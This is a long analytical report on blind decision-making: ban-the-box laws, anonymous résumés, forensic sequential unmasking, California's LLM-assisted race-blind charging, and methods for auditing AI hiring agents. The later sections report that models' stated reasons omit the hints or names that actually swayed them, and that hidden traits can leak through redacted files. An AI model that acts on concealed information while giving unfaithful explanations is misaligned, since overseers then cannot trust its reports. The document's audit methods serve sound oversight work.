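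In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied one employer, the University of Texas Medical Branch. In September 2014 it adopted both an access rule, which stopped it from asking about criminal records before a conditional offer, and a use rule, which restricted the convictions that could justify withdrawing an offer. Among 22,946 applications that reached the background check between 2012 and 2018, the share from people with a record did not rise after the change. They also remained less likely than applicants without one to start work after the check, so the use rule had no visible effect either.

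One finding suggests that managers were not breaking the rule by asking about records. After the change, fewer people with a drunk-driving conviction reached the background check, even though such a conviction made no measurable difference at that stage. Managers who were secretly asking about records would have had little reason to turn those people away. Weiss and colleagues suggest that managers relied more on impressions of personality, which correlate with some offenses. They had no data on race and no comparison group, so this is only a reasonable guess about one hospital system.

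People who accept the callback results still disagree about what they imply. The Cato Institute's *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, a research brief based on Doleac and Hansen's work, argues that more information helps the best candidates avoid discrimination. In one study that Doleac and Hansen cite, drug testing by employers raised Black employment, apparently because it let people prove that they didn't use drugs. The law professor Noah Zatz disagrees in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, arguing that the harm should be blamed on employers' racial stereotyping, which is already illegal, and not on the delay. Zatz seems right about who is responsible, but that doesn't help an applicant who gets no callback. Patty and Penn (2022) use a formal model to show that, depending on the labor market, hiding the record can benefit both the employer and the applicant,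 harm both, or benefit either one while harming the other.

### Anonymous résumés in France

An experiment by the French public employment service removed names and other identifying details from résumés, whereas ban-the-box laws hide criminal records but leave names visible. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports that firms could choose whether to take part, and that the researchers then randomly assigned participating firms to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés.

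Firms that received anonymous résumés interviewed and hired fewer minority candidates. In the team's earlier report, *Évaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (2011), candidates from immigrant backgrounds or poor neighborhoods had about a 1 in 10 chance of an interview with ordinary résumés and about a 1 in 22 chance with anonymous ones.

The first of the two reasons Behaghel and colleagues offer is that the firms volunteered. Employers willing to try anonymous hiring were probably already treating minority candidates well, or even favoring them, and the anonymous résumé stopped them from doing so. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a firm that discriminates were required to take part. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* likewise concludes that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it, and warns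 that they may just postpone it to the interview.

The other reason is that recruiters judge bad signs more leniently when they know who the candidate is. A recruiter who knows that a candidate faces discrimination may give less weight to a spell of unemployment, while one who doesn't see the name counts it in full. Similarly, a reader who knew about the dispatcher applicant's treatment might well ignore her eleven-month gap.

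### Blind orchestra auditions

From the 1970s, American orchestras increasingly had musicians audition behind a screen, sometimes with a carpet to muffle their footsteps. Most orchestras removed the screen before the final round. For *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse collected audition records from eight major orchestras, covering about 7,000 musicians. They report that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent and multiplied her chance of winning the final round.

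The dispute is about how much the data can support. In a simple comparison, women did worse relative to men in blind rounds than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse thought this was because screens had encouraged a wider range of women to audition. They therefore compared the same musicians across blind and open rounds, which controls for ability but relies on the much smaller number who had played in both. Many of the resulting estimates have large standard errors, and in semifinal rounds the screen appeared to hurt women. They disclosed both problems in their abstract.

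In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen drew attention to the simple comparison, and the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that the estimates were too noisy to support the famous numbers. These criticisms seem fair, but they leave open whether screens help women, because the data are also too noisy to show that the effect is zero.

Screens also suit auditions unusually well. The jury can still hear almost everything it needs to judge, and the playing reveals little about the player's sex. Removing the name from a résumé takes away context and still leaves plenty of clues to the applicant's identity, so even a large effect in orchestras would be weak evidence about the effect of anonymizing résumés.

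### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners have a procedure that is closer to a staged barrier than any of these. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and said it was the mistaken Mayfield match. In fact, each pair was one that the same examiner had judged a match years earlier. Four of the five changed their conclusion.

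Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts DNA data from a real rape case but withheld the background. The original analysts, who knew that another suspect had accused the man being tested, had concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded him and four found the data inconclusive. Because the 17 disagreed among themselves, some of the difference may be ordinary variation between analysts, but the results suggest that background information can sway experts when the evidence is ambiguous.

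Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). The analyst interprets the DNA from the crime scene and writes down which genetic profiles could have contributed to it before seeing any known person's profile. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA is expected to be there, such as the victim, and sees the suspect's profile last. A later version by Dror and colleagues (2015) lets examiners revise their first judgment afterwards, but restricts the changes and requires examiners to record them.

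This differs from the hiring laws because the first judgment is written down. Under a ban-the-box law, an employer doesn't have to write down what it thought of an applicant before seeing their criminal record, so it can find a new fault in the interview afterwards. When an examiner changes a recorded judgment, both versions remain, and the event that came between them is known. Under California's race-blind charging, prosecutors also record a first decision before they see the full file.

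Freezing the dispatcher applicant's scores once her medical file opens would serve the same purpose. Direct evidence that sequential unmasking works is limited. The experiments show that context can change experts' conclusions, which is a good reason to delay it, but they don't measure how many errors the method prevents in working laboratories.

### The case for awareness

Some computer scientists and economists think that withholding the protected trait is the wrong goal. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly:

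D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The distance d measures how different the two people are *for the task at hand*. If d is 0.05, their chances of an offer may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

Choosing d, the measure of similarity, is difficult because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. In one of the paper's examples, one group steers its most talented students toward engineering and another steers them toward finance. An employer that doesn't know this and selects for finance gets the most talented students from only one of the groups. To measure similarity properly, the employer has to know which group each person belongs to.

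In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) separate the estimate of how someone will perform from the decision that uses it. They argue that someone who cares about fairness should still want the most accurate estimate, and should pursue fairness when setting the cutoffs. Using data on American students, they found that a predictor of college grades that used race ranked applicants better than one that did not. A college using it could admit stronger students while keeping the same share of Black students.

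The earlier hiring example shows how this could hurt the dispatcher. Of 1,000 applicants, 130 have a year-long gap, and 40 of those have the health condition. Suppose a gap due to illness has little bearing on future work, so only 4 of the 40 would do the job badly, compared with 45 of the other 90. An agent that can't see health has to give all 130 the same estimated chance of doing badly, 49 in 130, or about 38 percent. If the company rejects anyone above 25 percent, it rejects all of them. An agent that could see health would estimate 10 percent for the 40 and 50 percent for the rest, and would pass all 40. With different numbers, knowing about the condition could hurt the 40 instead.

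For people who reach the gate, a defender of staged barriers can fairly answer that this is an argument against permanent blindness, since a staged barrier only delays the information. Once the dispatcher has an offer, the medical agent can read her file and the company can arrange what she needs. That later access does not help the 40 applicants in the example, whom the agent rejects before anyone may learn why they had a gap. The New Jersey and New York laws also only delayed access to the record, and employers still guessed about it.

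The company can recover some of the lost accuracy without opening the barrier. Someone not involved in the ranking could study past employees' health and performance, find that the gap is a poor predictor for some of them, and lower its weight for everyone. That would still be less accurate than treating the two groups differently. The dispatcher could also explain the gap herself, but if many applicants did that, those who didn't would look worse.

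The accuracy argument also leaves out privacy, one of the Ninth Circuit's reasons for the sequence in *Leonel*. A more accurate estimate doesn't compensate someone who had to reveal her epilepsy to a company that then didn't hire her. The case for awareness is stronger for race, which a name often reveals anyway, than for an invisible illness.

### Which results could carry over to AI agents

AI screening agents would probably guess too, since models can infer hidden traits from what remains in a file. They may not have the same motive, because an agent doesn't lose time to a pointless interview and has no reason of its own to avoid applicants who might fail a later check. But the company can recreate the incentive that Doleac and Hansen describe, for example by telling the agent to minimize withdrawn offers or by letting it learn from past ones.

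An AI agent might also guess better than the employers in New Jersey and New York, who overestimated the importance of race and overlooked the GED. A model trained on enough data could use the GED, the stronger predictor. Its guesses would then be more accurate and harder to notice, because a preference for diplomas looks like an ordinary hiring standard and an audit that only swapped names would not detect it.

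The French explanation about leniency can also apply to AI systems, because any system that would have excused a gap after learning the reason will judge it more harshly when the reason is missing. The other French explanation, about which firms sign up, could apply equally to companies that volunteer to test a barrier on their AI agents.

The hope behind ban-the-box laws, that meeting someone makes it harder to reject them, depends most on human psychology. There is little reason to expect this effect in an agent that opens the criminal record in a fresh context window, with no memory of the interview. If the window includes the interview notes, they may or may not soften the agent's judgment, and the company would have to test that. When software makes the decision, delaying access to the record therefore can't replace a rule about what the record may influence once it is open.

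Sequential unmasking should be easier with software than with people. An examiner who has heard about a confession can't choose to forget it, and one who has signed a first judgment may defend it out of pride. If anyone disputes the screening agent's score, a company can rerun the agent on the same inputs. The company should also keep that score out of the medical agent's context, since models that see an earlier score tend to move their own toward it.

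## Race-blind charging in California, a barrier in daily use

Forensic examiners who use sequential unmasking write down a first judgment before they see the rest of the file. Since January 1, 2025, California has required prosecutors to do something similar. They decide whether to charge a suspect after reading a police report with racial details removed, then read the full file and decide again. If the second decision differs from the first, they must record why.

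In at least half of the state's counties, language models do the redacting, but prosecutors make both decisions. The dispatcher company, by contrast, needs to keep information away from an AI agent. California's experience is therefore good evidence about how well AI can redact and how a staged barrier works in ordinary offices, but it can't show how an AI decision-maker would behave behind one.

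### What Penal Code section 741 requires

The legislature passed the law in 2022 by a combined vote of 117 to 0, according to the Daily Journal's *Guide for 'race blind' charging decisions suggests artificial intelligence* (2024). The details below come from *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026), a ruling by the Commission on State Mandates, which decides when California must repay local governments for new duties.

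State guidelines list three "direct means" of identifying someone's race: their stated race or ethnicity, their first or last name, and their skin color or complexion. Prosecutors' offices must remove these details for suspects, victims and witnesses from at least the narrative, the part of a police report that describes events in prose. Software may do this, or staff who have no part in charging may do it by hand.

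A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts then decides whether to charge the case. The prosecutor may also consider other evidence, as long as it doesn't reveal those facts. Every case then goes to a second review with the unredacted report and all the evidence, and the prosecutor chooses specific charges only at this stage. The blind decision isn't binding, so a case rejected at the first review can still end in charges.

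If the decision changes in either direction, the office must note the change and the reason in the case record. Anyone can request this information after sentencing or after the office drops all charges, unless legal privilege or another law protects it. When an office can't put a case through blind review, it must record why and disclose the reason on request. Counties must collect the resulting data and make it available to researchers.

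The gate opens when the prosecutor records a first decision. A prosecutor in a hurry could open it by marking every report "charge", much as an employer could send every applicant an instant job offer. Courts and the EEOC require job offers to be real, but section 741 does not specify how carefully the prosecutor must read the redacted report.

The law is an access rule, but a narrower one than the rule in *Leonel*. The office may hold the full file from the start and must keep it only from the person making the first decision. The use rule comes from a separate law, the Racial Justice Act of 2020, which forbids the state to seek a conviction on the basis of race.

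The disclosure rule covers only switches between charging and not charging, which leaves a large gap. A prosecutor could mark a burglary "charge", learn the suspect's race, and then pick a more serious offense than they would have picked for a suspect of another race, and the record would show two matching decisions. Some of the best evidence of bias concerns the choice of offense. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell et al., 2021) cites a study of 36,659 people in the federal system that traced Black–white differences in sentences mainly to prosecutors' initial charges, particularly those with mandatory minimum sentences.

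Offices may also exclude ten kinds of cases:

- homicides
- hate crimes
- physical confrontations caught on video
- domestic violence and sex crimes
- gang crimes
- sexual assault, abuse or neglect cases that depend on a child's forensic interview or on interviews with several victims or defendants
- financial crimes with too many documents to redact
- public integrity cases, such as conflicts of interest
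- cases the office helped investigate
- cases that came from a grand jury

Some of these exclusions are unavoidable. A prosecutor can't recognize a hate crime without knowing who the people are, and one who helped investigate a case already knows who they are. But the list also excludes many of the cases with the heaviest penalties. Each office must disclose its exclusions and the reasons for them on request, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

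### How bc2 redacts a report

The most widely used tool is bc2, which the Computational Policy Lab at Harvard gives to prosecutors for free. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe how it works and test it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. They also built bc2, so they are evaluating their own tool, though the code and prompts are public.

First, a Microsoft computer vision service turns the police report into plain text, even if the report is handwritten or poorly scanned. GPT-4.1 then extracts the narratives and leaves out the form fields, which often state race, address and date of birth. A second call to GPT-4.1 replaces the racial details with placeholders. Finally, a quality check compares the result with the original, and bc2 tries again if too much other text has changed. The prosecutor reads the redacted narrative in the office's usual case software.

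Redaction depends heavily on context. "Will" may be a name or a verb, and "black" may describe a person or a car. Each person also needs the same placeholder throughout, such as "Victim 3" for a victim called Jane Doe, so bc2 keeps a list of the people it has already replaced and reuses it for later pages and related documents.

bc2 removes more than the law requires. It also hides hair color, hairstyle, eye color and precise locations, including streets, shops, parks and neighborhoods. Its placeholders preserve some of what a prosecutor needs from these details. If two events happened on the same street, both mention "Street 1".

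Some placeholders still reveal information. bc2 translates foreign-language quotes into English and marks them as translated, so the prosecutor learns that someone spoke another language, which in California is a fairly strong hint about race. Leaving out the mark would hide the use of another language, but the prosecutor would then mistake the translation for the person's own words.

The quality check is also loose. By default, it accepts a narrative if unexpected changes make up no more than 10 percent of the characters. It would catch a model that rewrote the whole story but would miss a dropped "not". The second review limits the damage because the prosecutor then reads the original.

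### What happened to the cases in 2025

In early 2025, Walia and colleagues asked all 58 counties how they were handling race-blind charging. Twenty-nine used bc2, 17 used another method, five were not complying and seven did not answer. A year later, 17 of the offices using bc2 supplied case counts for 2025. They had sent 164,058 cases to blind review and completed it for 119,030 of them, or 73 percent.

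Los Angeles accounts for most of the shortfall. It completed 58,625 of 93,091 reviews and gave no breakdown of the rest. The other 16 offices completed 85 percent. The software failed in 1,127 of their cases, and another 1,463 turned out to be ineligible. In the remaining 7,972, the prosecutor could not carry out a blind review, most often for these reasons:

| Reason | Times reported |
|---|---|
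| Prosecutor already knew or had seen identifying information | 3,680 |
| Narrative missing or incomplete | 1,678 |
| Redaction missed racial information | 1,138 |
| Prosecutor needed more information or evidence | 770 |
| Redacted narrative hard to read | 751 |

The most common failure was that prosecutors recognized the case from another source, such as a conversation with an officer, which no tool that edits documents can prevent. The reported count is probably too low, because it depends on prosecutors admitting what they know. A company using AI agents can largely avoid this problem by starting a fresh run of the model for each applicant.

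Walia and colleagues also report that offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698 percent of the reports that bc2 processed. This figure is probably too low, because it matches the 1,138 misses in the table divided by 162,931, the number of referrals without a reported software failure. That number includes referrals from Los Angeles, which didn't report a count of misses. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6 percent.

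Counties varied widely around that average. Contra Costa and San Luis Obispo both used bc2, but Contra Costa reported misses in 3.8 percent of its processed cases, while San Luis Obispo reported two misses in 10,737. Police in the two counties may write differently, but a gap this large suggests that some offices look for misses, or record them, much more carefully than others.

### How often the redaction misses something

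To measure accuracy more reliably, Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. Many were very short or already had names blacked out for public release, which would have made the test too easy for bc2. The main accuracy test therefore used 1,067 reports with narratives of at least 250 words and no earlier redactions.

A report fails the test if bc2 leaves in a single name, even in a 10,000-word narrative. The latest version failed on 3.3 percent of reports when judged on the three categories the law covers, and on 6.7 percent when judged on everything bc2 tries to remove. Before redaction, 98.2 and 99.7 percent of the reports, respectively, would have failed.

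Names are the only category that the other open-source tools in the test also try to remove in full:

| Tool | Reports with at least one name left in |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| bc1, the lab's 2019 tool, without local customization | 95.5% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, latest version | 2.1% |

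The strict document-level measure makes the weaker tools look worse at catching individual names than they are. If a tool catches 99 percent of names and a report contains 100 mentions, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The measure is still the right one for a barrier, because one surviving name can be enough to reveal someone's race.

bc2 also had a head start. The researchers found mistakes by running its first version on these reports, then rewrote the prompts. The first version had overlooked abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white female, for example. Its failure rate on the wider targets fell from 30.0 to 6.7 percent, but a fresh set of reports would probably produce a somewhat higher figure, as Walia and colleagues acknowledge. The results also describe the latest version, and some of the 119,030 cases may have gone through an earlier and less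 accurate one.

Another model, GPT-5.5, did most of the grading. It was sometimes too strict, counting a person's height or the name of a county as a miss. It was also told to flag police officers' names, which section 741 doesn't list. To correct for its errors, a person checked 103 reports, but only 25 had narratives long enough for the main test. If GPT-5.5 overlooked a name in one report out of 50, a sample of 25 would have a good chance of including no such report. The 3.3 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it isn't precise to a tenth of a percent.

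### How well race can be guessed afterwards

A report can pass this test and still make the suspect's race fairly obvious. Walia and colleagues measured this on 1,445 reports, each about one arrested person whose race the police had recorded. About 55 percent of these people were white and 36 percent were Black.

The language model Grok 4.3 read each report and rated many kinds of clues separately, including names, neighborhoods, clothing, cars and ways of speaking. A rating of 0 meant strong evidence that the person was white, and 100 meant strong evidence that they were not. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict race from the ratings. To simulate a redaction, they deleted the ratings for the clues it would remove and retrained the regression.

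They scored the predictions with AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one report about a non-white person and one about a white person. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the first a higher score s for being non-white, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(s₁ > s₂) + ½ P(s₁ = s₂)

Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Walia and colleagues compared only reports from the same county, because prosecutors already know which county they work in.

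| Information available | Within-county AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What remains after the redaction the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Background facts only | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The background facts are mainly the alleged offense and the county's population, which no redaction can hide from a prosecutor. They set the practical minimum of 0.529. After the redaction the law requires, the AUC is still 0.702 − 0.529 = 0.173 above that minimum. bc2 removes 0.702 − 0.627 = 0.075 of this:

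0.075 / 0.173 ≈ 43.4 percent

The paper reports 43.1 percent, and the small difference is consistent with rounding in the published AUCs. By the same method, the legal minimum removes about 41 percent of the avoidable signal in an unredacted report, and bc2 removes about 66 percent.

The confidence intervals around these percentages are wide. The percentages also assume perfect redaction. The researchers deleted ratings instead of running the test on bc2's actual output, so names that bc2 missed could not help the model guess. A prosecutor with years of experience in one county might notice clues that Grok did not, or miss some that it found.

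There is a little evidence on human readers. In the 2021 study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, an expert read narratives redacted by the lab's earlier tool and estimated whether a Black person was involved. The expert's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a model given only the alleged offenses. These figures aren't directly comparable with the newer ones, but here too the reader did somewhat better than the unavoidable facts alone would allow.

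### Obeying the rule and achieving its purpose

An office can comply fully with section 741 and still give its prosecutors reports from which a simple model ranks about 70 percent of pairs correctly by race. The law protects names but permits addresses, although in a segregated city an address may be the better clue to race. Walia and colleagues therefore recommend that California add locations and more physical descriptions to the list of protected information.

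The dispatcher company could make the same mistake. If its rule covered only diagnoses, medications and doctors' names, a redaction tool could score 100 percent while leaving in the mention of the epilepsy charity. The company would have to test separately whether the tool removes what the rule lists and whether a reader can still guess at an illness.

Redacting everything that hints at race would make the reports much less useful. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's quotes in African American Vernacular English, for instance, because the prosecutor needs the victim's own words. Someone has to decide which clues are worth keeping, and measuring how well race can be predicted from the redacted reports only shows how much each choice reveals.

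Prosecutors may also guess the race that redaction hides. If most people arrested in a county belong to one group, a prosecutor might assume that every unnamed suspect does too. Walia and colleagues point out that this could penalize everyone equally and make decisions worse overall. Employers have made similar guesses under ban-the-box laws, so the concern is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens in charging.

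### Whether blind review changes charging decisions

In the earliest test, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tried blind review of felony cases at a large county office, apparently San Francisco's, where past decisions already showed little evidence that race affected charging. Blind review did not substantially change the overall charging rate, and rates for each racial group were similar with and without redaction. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and it could not show how blind review would affect charging in an office with more bias.

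Yolo County, which built blind review into its case software in 2021 and became the model for the state law, had a similar experience. Its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, told Route Fifty (*County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm*, 2021) that there was no evidence of prosecutors changing their minds after learning a suspect's race. This is reassuring, but it would also be true if prosecutors had already guessed the race from the redacted report, or if they kept their first decision to avoid writing an explanation.

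*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023) registers a randomized trial that should give a better answer. A computer assigns each incoming case to either the ordinary procedure or the two-stage one. The plan covers 49,000 cases at five sites, with 34,380 under blind review and 14,620 in the control group. The main outcome is whether blind review narrows the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else.

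The researchers also planned to measure how long blind review takes and whether it changes overall charging rates. They thought prosecutors might charge more people if not seeing names and neighborhoods made them less empathetic. Prosecutors might also make whichever initial decision they were least likely to have to reverse.

The researchers revised the trial's plan in December 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists register trials in advance. They increased the number of cases from 13,000 and changed the main comparison, which had been between non-white and white arrestees. Both changes came before the planned start in January 2025, so the researchers were presumably not choosing an outcome to fit the data.

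The trial may still miss a small effect. The researchers assumed that Black and Hispanic arrestees face charges 2.75 percentage points more often and that blind review removes 90 percent of this gap. Under those assumptions, 81.3 percent of simulated trials detected the effect. If the real gap is half that size, the trial would be fairly likely to show no effect even if the barrier worked.

*Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) says that Jackson County, Missouri, and King County, Washington, were testing blind review. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind* also mentions California offices. It isn't obvious how those offices could supply a control group after January 2025, since state law requires blind review in every case that an office doesn't exclude. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently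 ended, but no results seem to have been published by early December.

### Offices that did not comply, and what critics say

Five counties told the researchers they were not complying in early 2025: Alameda, Alpine, Glenn, San Francisco and Solano. Money was a common reason. San Francisco's district attorney said the office needed about $1.4 million for software and roughly seven new staff, according to Poggio. GovTech's *Shifting to 'Race-Blind' Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys' Technology* reports that the change was much easier for offices whose case software already included redaction.

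Race-blind charging costs money even when the redaction software is free. Santa Clara County uses bc2 and still estimated its costs at about $2 million in the first fiscal year, partly for connecting bc2 to its case system and training staff. Sutter County, which is much smaller, paid a private vendor and put its costs at $39,160. The city of Sacramento redacts by hand and estimated that the law takes its two charging attorneys an extra 20 hours a week.

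The California District Attorneys Association (2025) called the law's goal "laudable" and asked the state to pay for it. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates agreed 6 to 0 that the state must repay the required costs, which the local governments that brought the claim had estimated at $50 million statewide. The Commission's *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* case page lists proposed repayment rules from November 12, 2026.

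Time may be harder to find than money. Offices using bc2 told the lab, anecdotally, that blind review added about 20 percent to the time they spent on a case. When a suspect is in custody, prosecutors usually have two court days to file charges. Forty-five district attorneys wrote in *Letter from District Attorneys Across California in Support of Test Claim 24-TC-07* (2025) that police reports often arrive the day before the deadline, or only hours before it. Under that pressure, a prosecutor could easily treat the first decision as a formality.

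Photos and videos are another problem, because bc2 redacts only text. Prosecutors can leave them for the second review. If the case depends on them, prosecutors can skip blind review where an exclusion applies. As police receive more video from phones and security cameras, a text-based barrier may cover a smaller share of cases.

Some prosecutors also resented the law because they felt that complying meant admitting to a bias they didn't think they had. Public defenders have other objections. Brendon Woods, Alameda County's chief public defender, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighborhoods and that prosecutors eventually learn the person's race anyway. Some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race openly, as a reason for leniency. Blind review would prevent this at the first decision but not the second.

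Chohlas-Wood agrees that blind charging can't correct disparities in who the police arrest. A redacted report still reflects the officer's choice of whom to stop and what to write down.

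## How compliance could be verified

A prosecutor who writes down both charging decisions leaves a record, but outsiders still have to trust the prosecutor about what they knew at each point. The dispatcher applicant has the same problem if the company rejects her and says that its barrier held. That statement combines four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

1. No agent that ranked her had her medical information before the firm offer.
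2. Her score and the offer decision did not depend on that information.
3. The rest of her file did not give it away.
4. The system that passed the tests is the one that scored her.

A company can be right about only some of these claims. If it locks the medical file properly but its screening agent infers illness from the résumé, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

### Access logs and what they miss

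An access log records each time a person or program opens a file. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the company can edit it after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable by linking the entries together:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ)

Here eₜ is the new entry and hₜ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before it. The function H turns the two into a new fingerprint, a short string that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different text. If the company later moves "medical file opened" from Tuesday to Thursday, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The company could send the latest fingerprint to a regulator every evening. It then couldn't change an earlier day's entries without producing a mismatch, and the regulator would hold no medical data.

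The fingerprints prove only that nobody has changed the log since the company sent them, not that the entries were true or that the company logged everything. An outside service could close one gap by holding the key to the medical file and releasing it only after writing a log entry. Nobody could then open the encrypted copy without the access being logged.

Information that arrives by an unlogged route, such as a cover letter, a pasted note or an old memory, is harder to detect because the log would contain no record of early access. The best remedy is to log the agent's whole context window for every call, since anything it read in that run must be there. An auditor can then search that text instead of trying to imagine every possible route. The search could still miss a hint or a coded message, and the saved prompts would be sensitive and need protection.

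A log that starts when a file reaches the pipeline also does not record when the company asked for the information, which was the decisive question in *Leonel*. An outside investigator can easily check this by applying for the job and saving every form.

### Paired tests and why they need pairs

A complete log can show whether any agent opened the medical file before a firm offer, because that rule applies to each run separately. The log isn't enough to show that decisions before the offer didn't depend on the file, because this requirement, called noninterference, is a rule about a whole set of runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call such a rule a hyperproperty in *Hyperproperties* (2010).

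If a system always gives the same output for the same input, two runs that differ only in the protected information are enough to expose any violation of noninterference. A paired test searches for two such runs. A changed score proves a violation, but testing more pairs without finding one never proves noninterference, because the scores in the next pair might differ.

Unchanged results can still put a limit on how often the protected information matters. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent pairs and finds no changed decisions. If the true rate of changes were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

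p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. Among 100,000 applicants, a rate just under 0.1 percent would still mean almost 100 changed decisions.

The limit assumes that the 3,000 pairs are independent. If the auditor makes them by writing 100 variations of each of 30 résumés, and all variations of a résumé behave alike, the test has only 30 independent cases and the limit rises to about 9.5 percent. The pairs also have to resemble the real applicants. If only 15 of the 3,000 involve epilepsy, zero changes among those 15 is compatible with a rate of up to 18 percent for people like the dispatcher.

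The auditor also has to change the information everywhere the pipeline might hold it, including old memory notes, the accommodations letter and past applicants' medical results. The auditor should count changed decisions in both directions, because an average gap of zero isn't evidence that the information made no difference. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, every model released since 2024 gave the two names different answers in at least 547 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.3 percent. Several of these models still had average racial gaps close to zero because most of the changes canceled out.

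### When the same file gets different answers

That study set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time. Responses from commercial services often vary even at that setting, because how a server groups requests slightly changes the arithmetic. In 2025 Horace He of the company Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses.

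This makes a changed decision hard to interpret. Suppose the screening agent passes a borderline applicant 90 percent of the time when her record contains no epilepsy, and 80 percent of the time when it does:

| Two runs compared | Chance that the decisions differ |
|---|---|
| No epilepsy in either run | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Epilepsy in both runs | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
| Epilepsy in one run only | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% |

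Runs on identical files differ 25 percent of the time on average, so the medical record adds only 1 percentage point in the last comparison. An auditor who ran only that comparison might conclude that the record decides a quarter of these cases. Without the repeated runs, an agent that ignored the record completely would also fail the test.

That single point of extra disagreement understates the effect, because epilepsy lowers the applicant's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If q and q′ are the two chances of passing, the extra disagreement always equals (q − q′)², here 0.1² = 0.01. The auditor should therefore compare the pass rates as well. For one borderline file, about 200 runs of each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point difference.

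The squared measure is still useful across many files. If epilepsy raises the pass rates of some applicants by 10 percentage points and lowers those of as many others by 10, the average difference is zero, but the extra disagreement is 1 percentage point because squared differences can't cancel out. Detecting that disagreement takes many runs, but comparing the agent's numerical scores would usually take fewer, because a pass or fail discards most of the information in a score.

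### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the screening agent whether it considered the applicant's health would be much easier. If it says yes, that would be worth investigating, but a denial is weak evidence of compliance, because models' hiring decisions have varied with the candidate's name even when the models gave only professional reasons.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models may mention hints more often, but the researchers needed to compare paired runs to detect the omissions.

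An explanation requested later is even less useful. A model asked in March to explain a decision it made in January has no memory of that decision. It reads the file and the score, then writes a plausible reason, much as it would for a decision it hadn't made.

### Testing what the remaining file reveals

An auditor can check whether redacted files reveal an illness by training a model to predict the illness from some of the files and testing it on the rest, as the Computational Policy Lab did for race in redacted police reports. The files must come from people whose health is known to someone outside the ranking.

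A predictor that does well proves that the clues are there, but not that the screening agent uses them. Poor performance is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one method, trained on one set of files, failed to find a pattern. The screening agent may be a stronger model, or its training data may have included relevant facts, such as that a former employer treats patients with epilepsy. At a minimum, the auditor should also test the screening model on the same prediction task.

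Averages can hide a serious leak as well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a condition. Five of them list a patient support group, which nobody else does, and the other 95 have files that look like everyone else's. Even the best possible predictor would then have an AUC of only:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

That score is barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but the files reveal the condition of five people with certainty. The auditor should therefore also report how confidently the predictor identifies the most exposed applicants.

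The test needs health data that an employer may be reluctant or forbidden to collect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias, which could make such tests easier in the European Union.

### Proving which system made the decision

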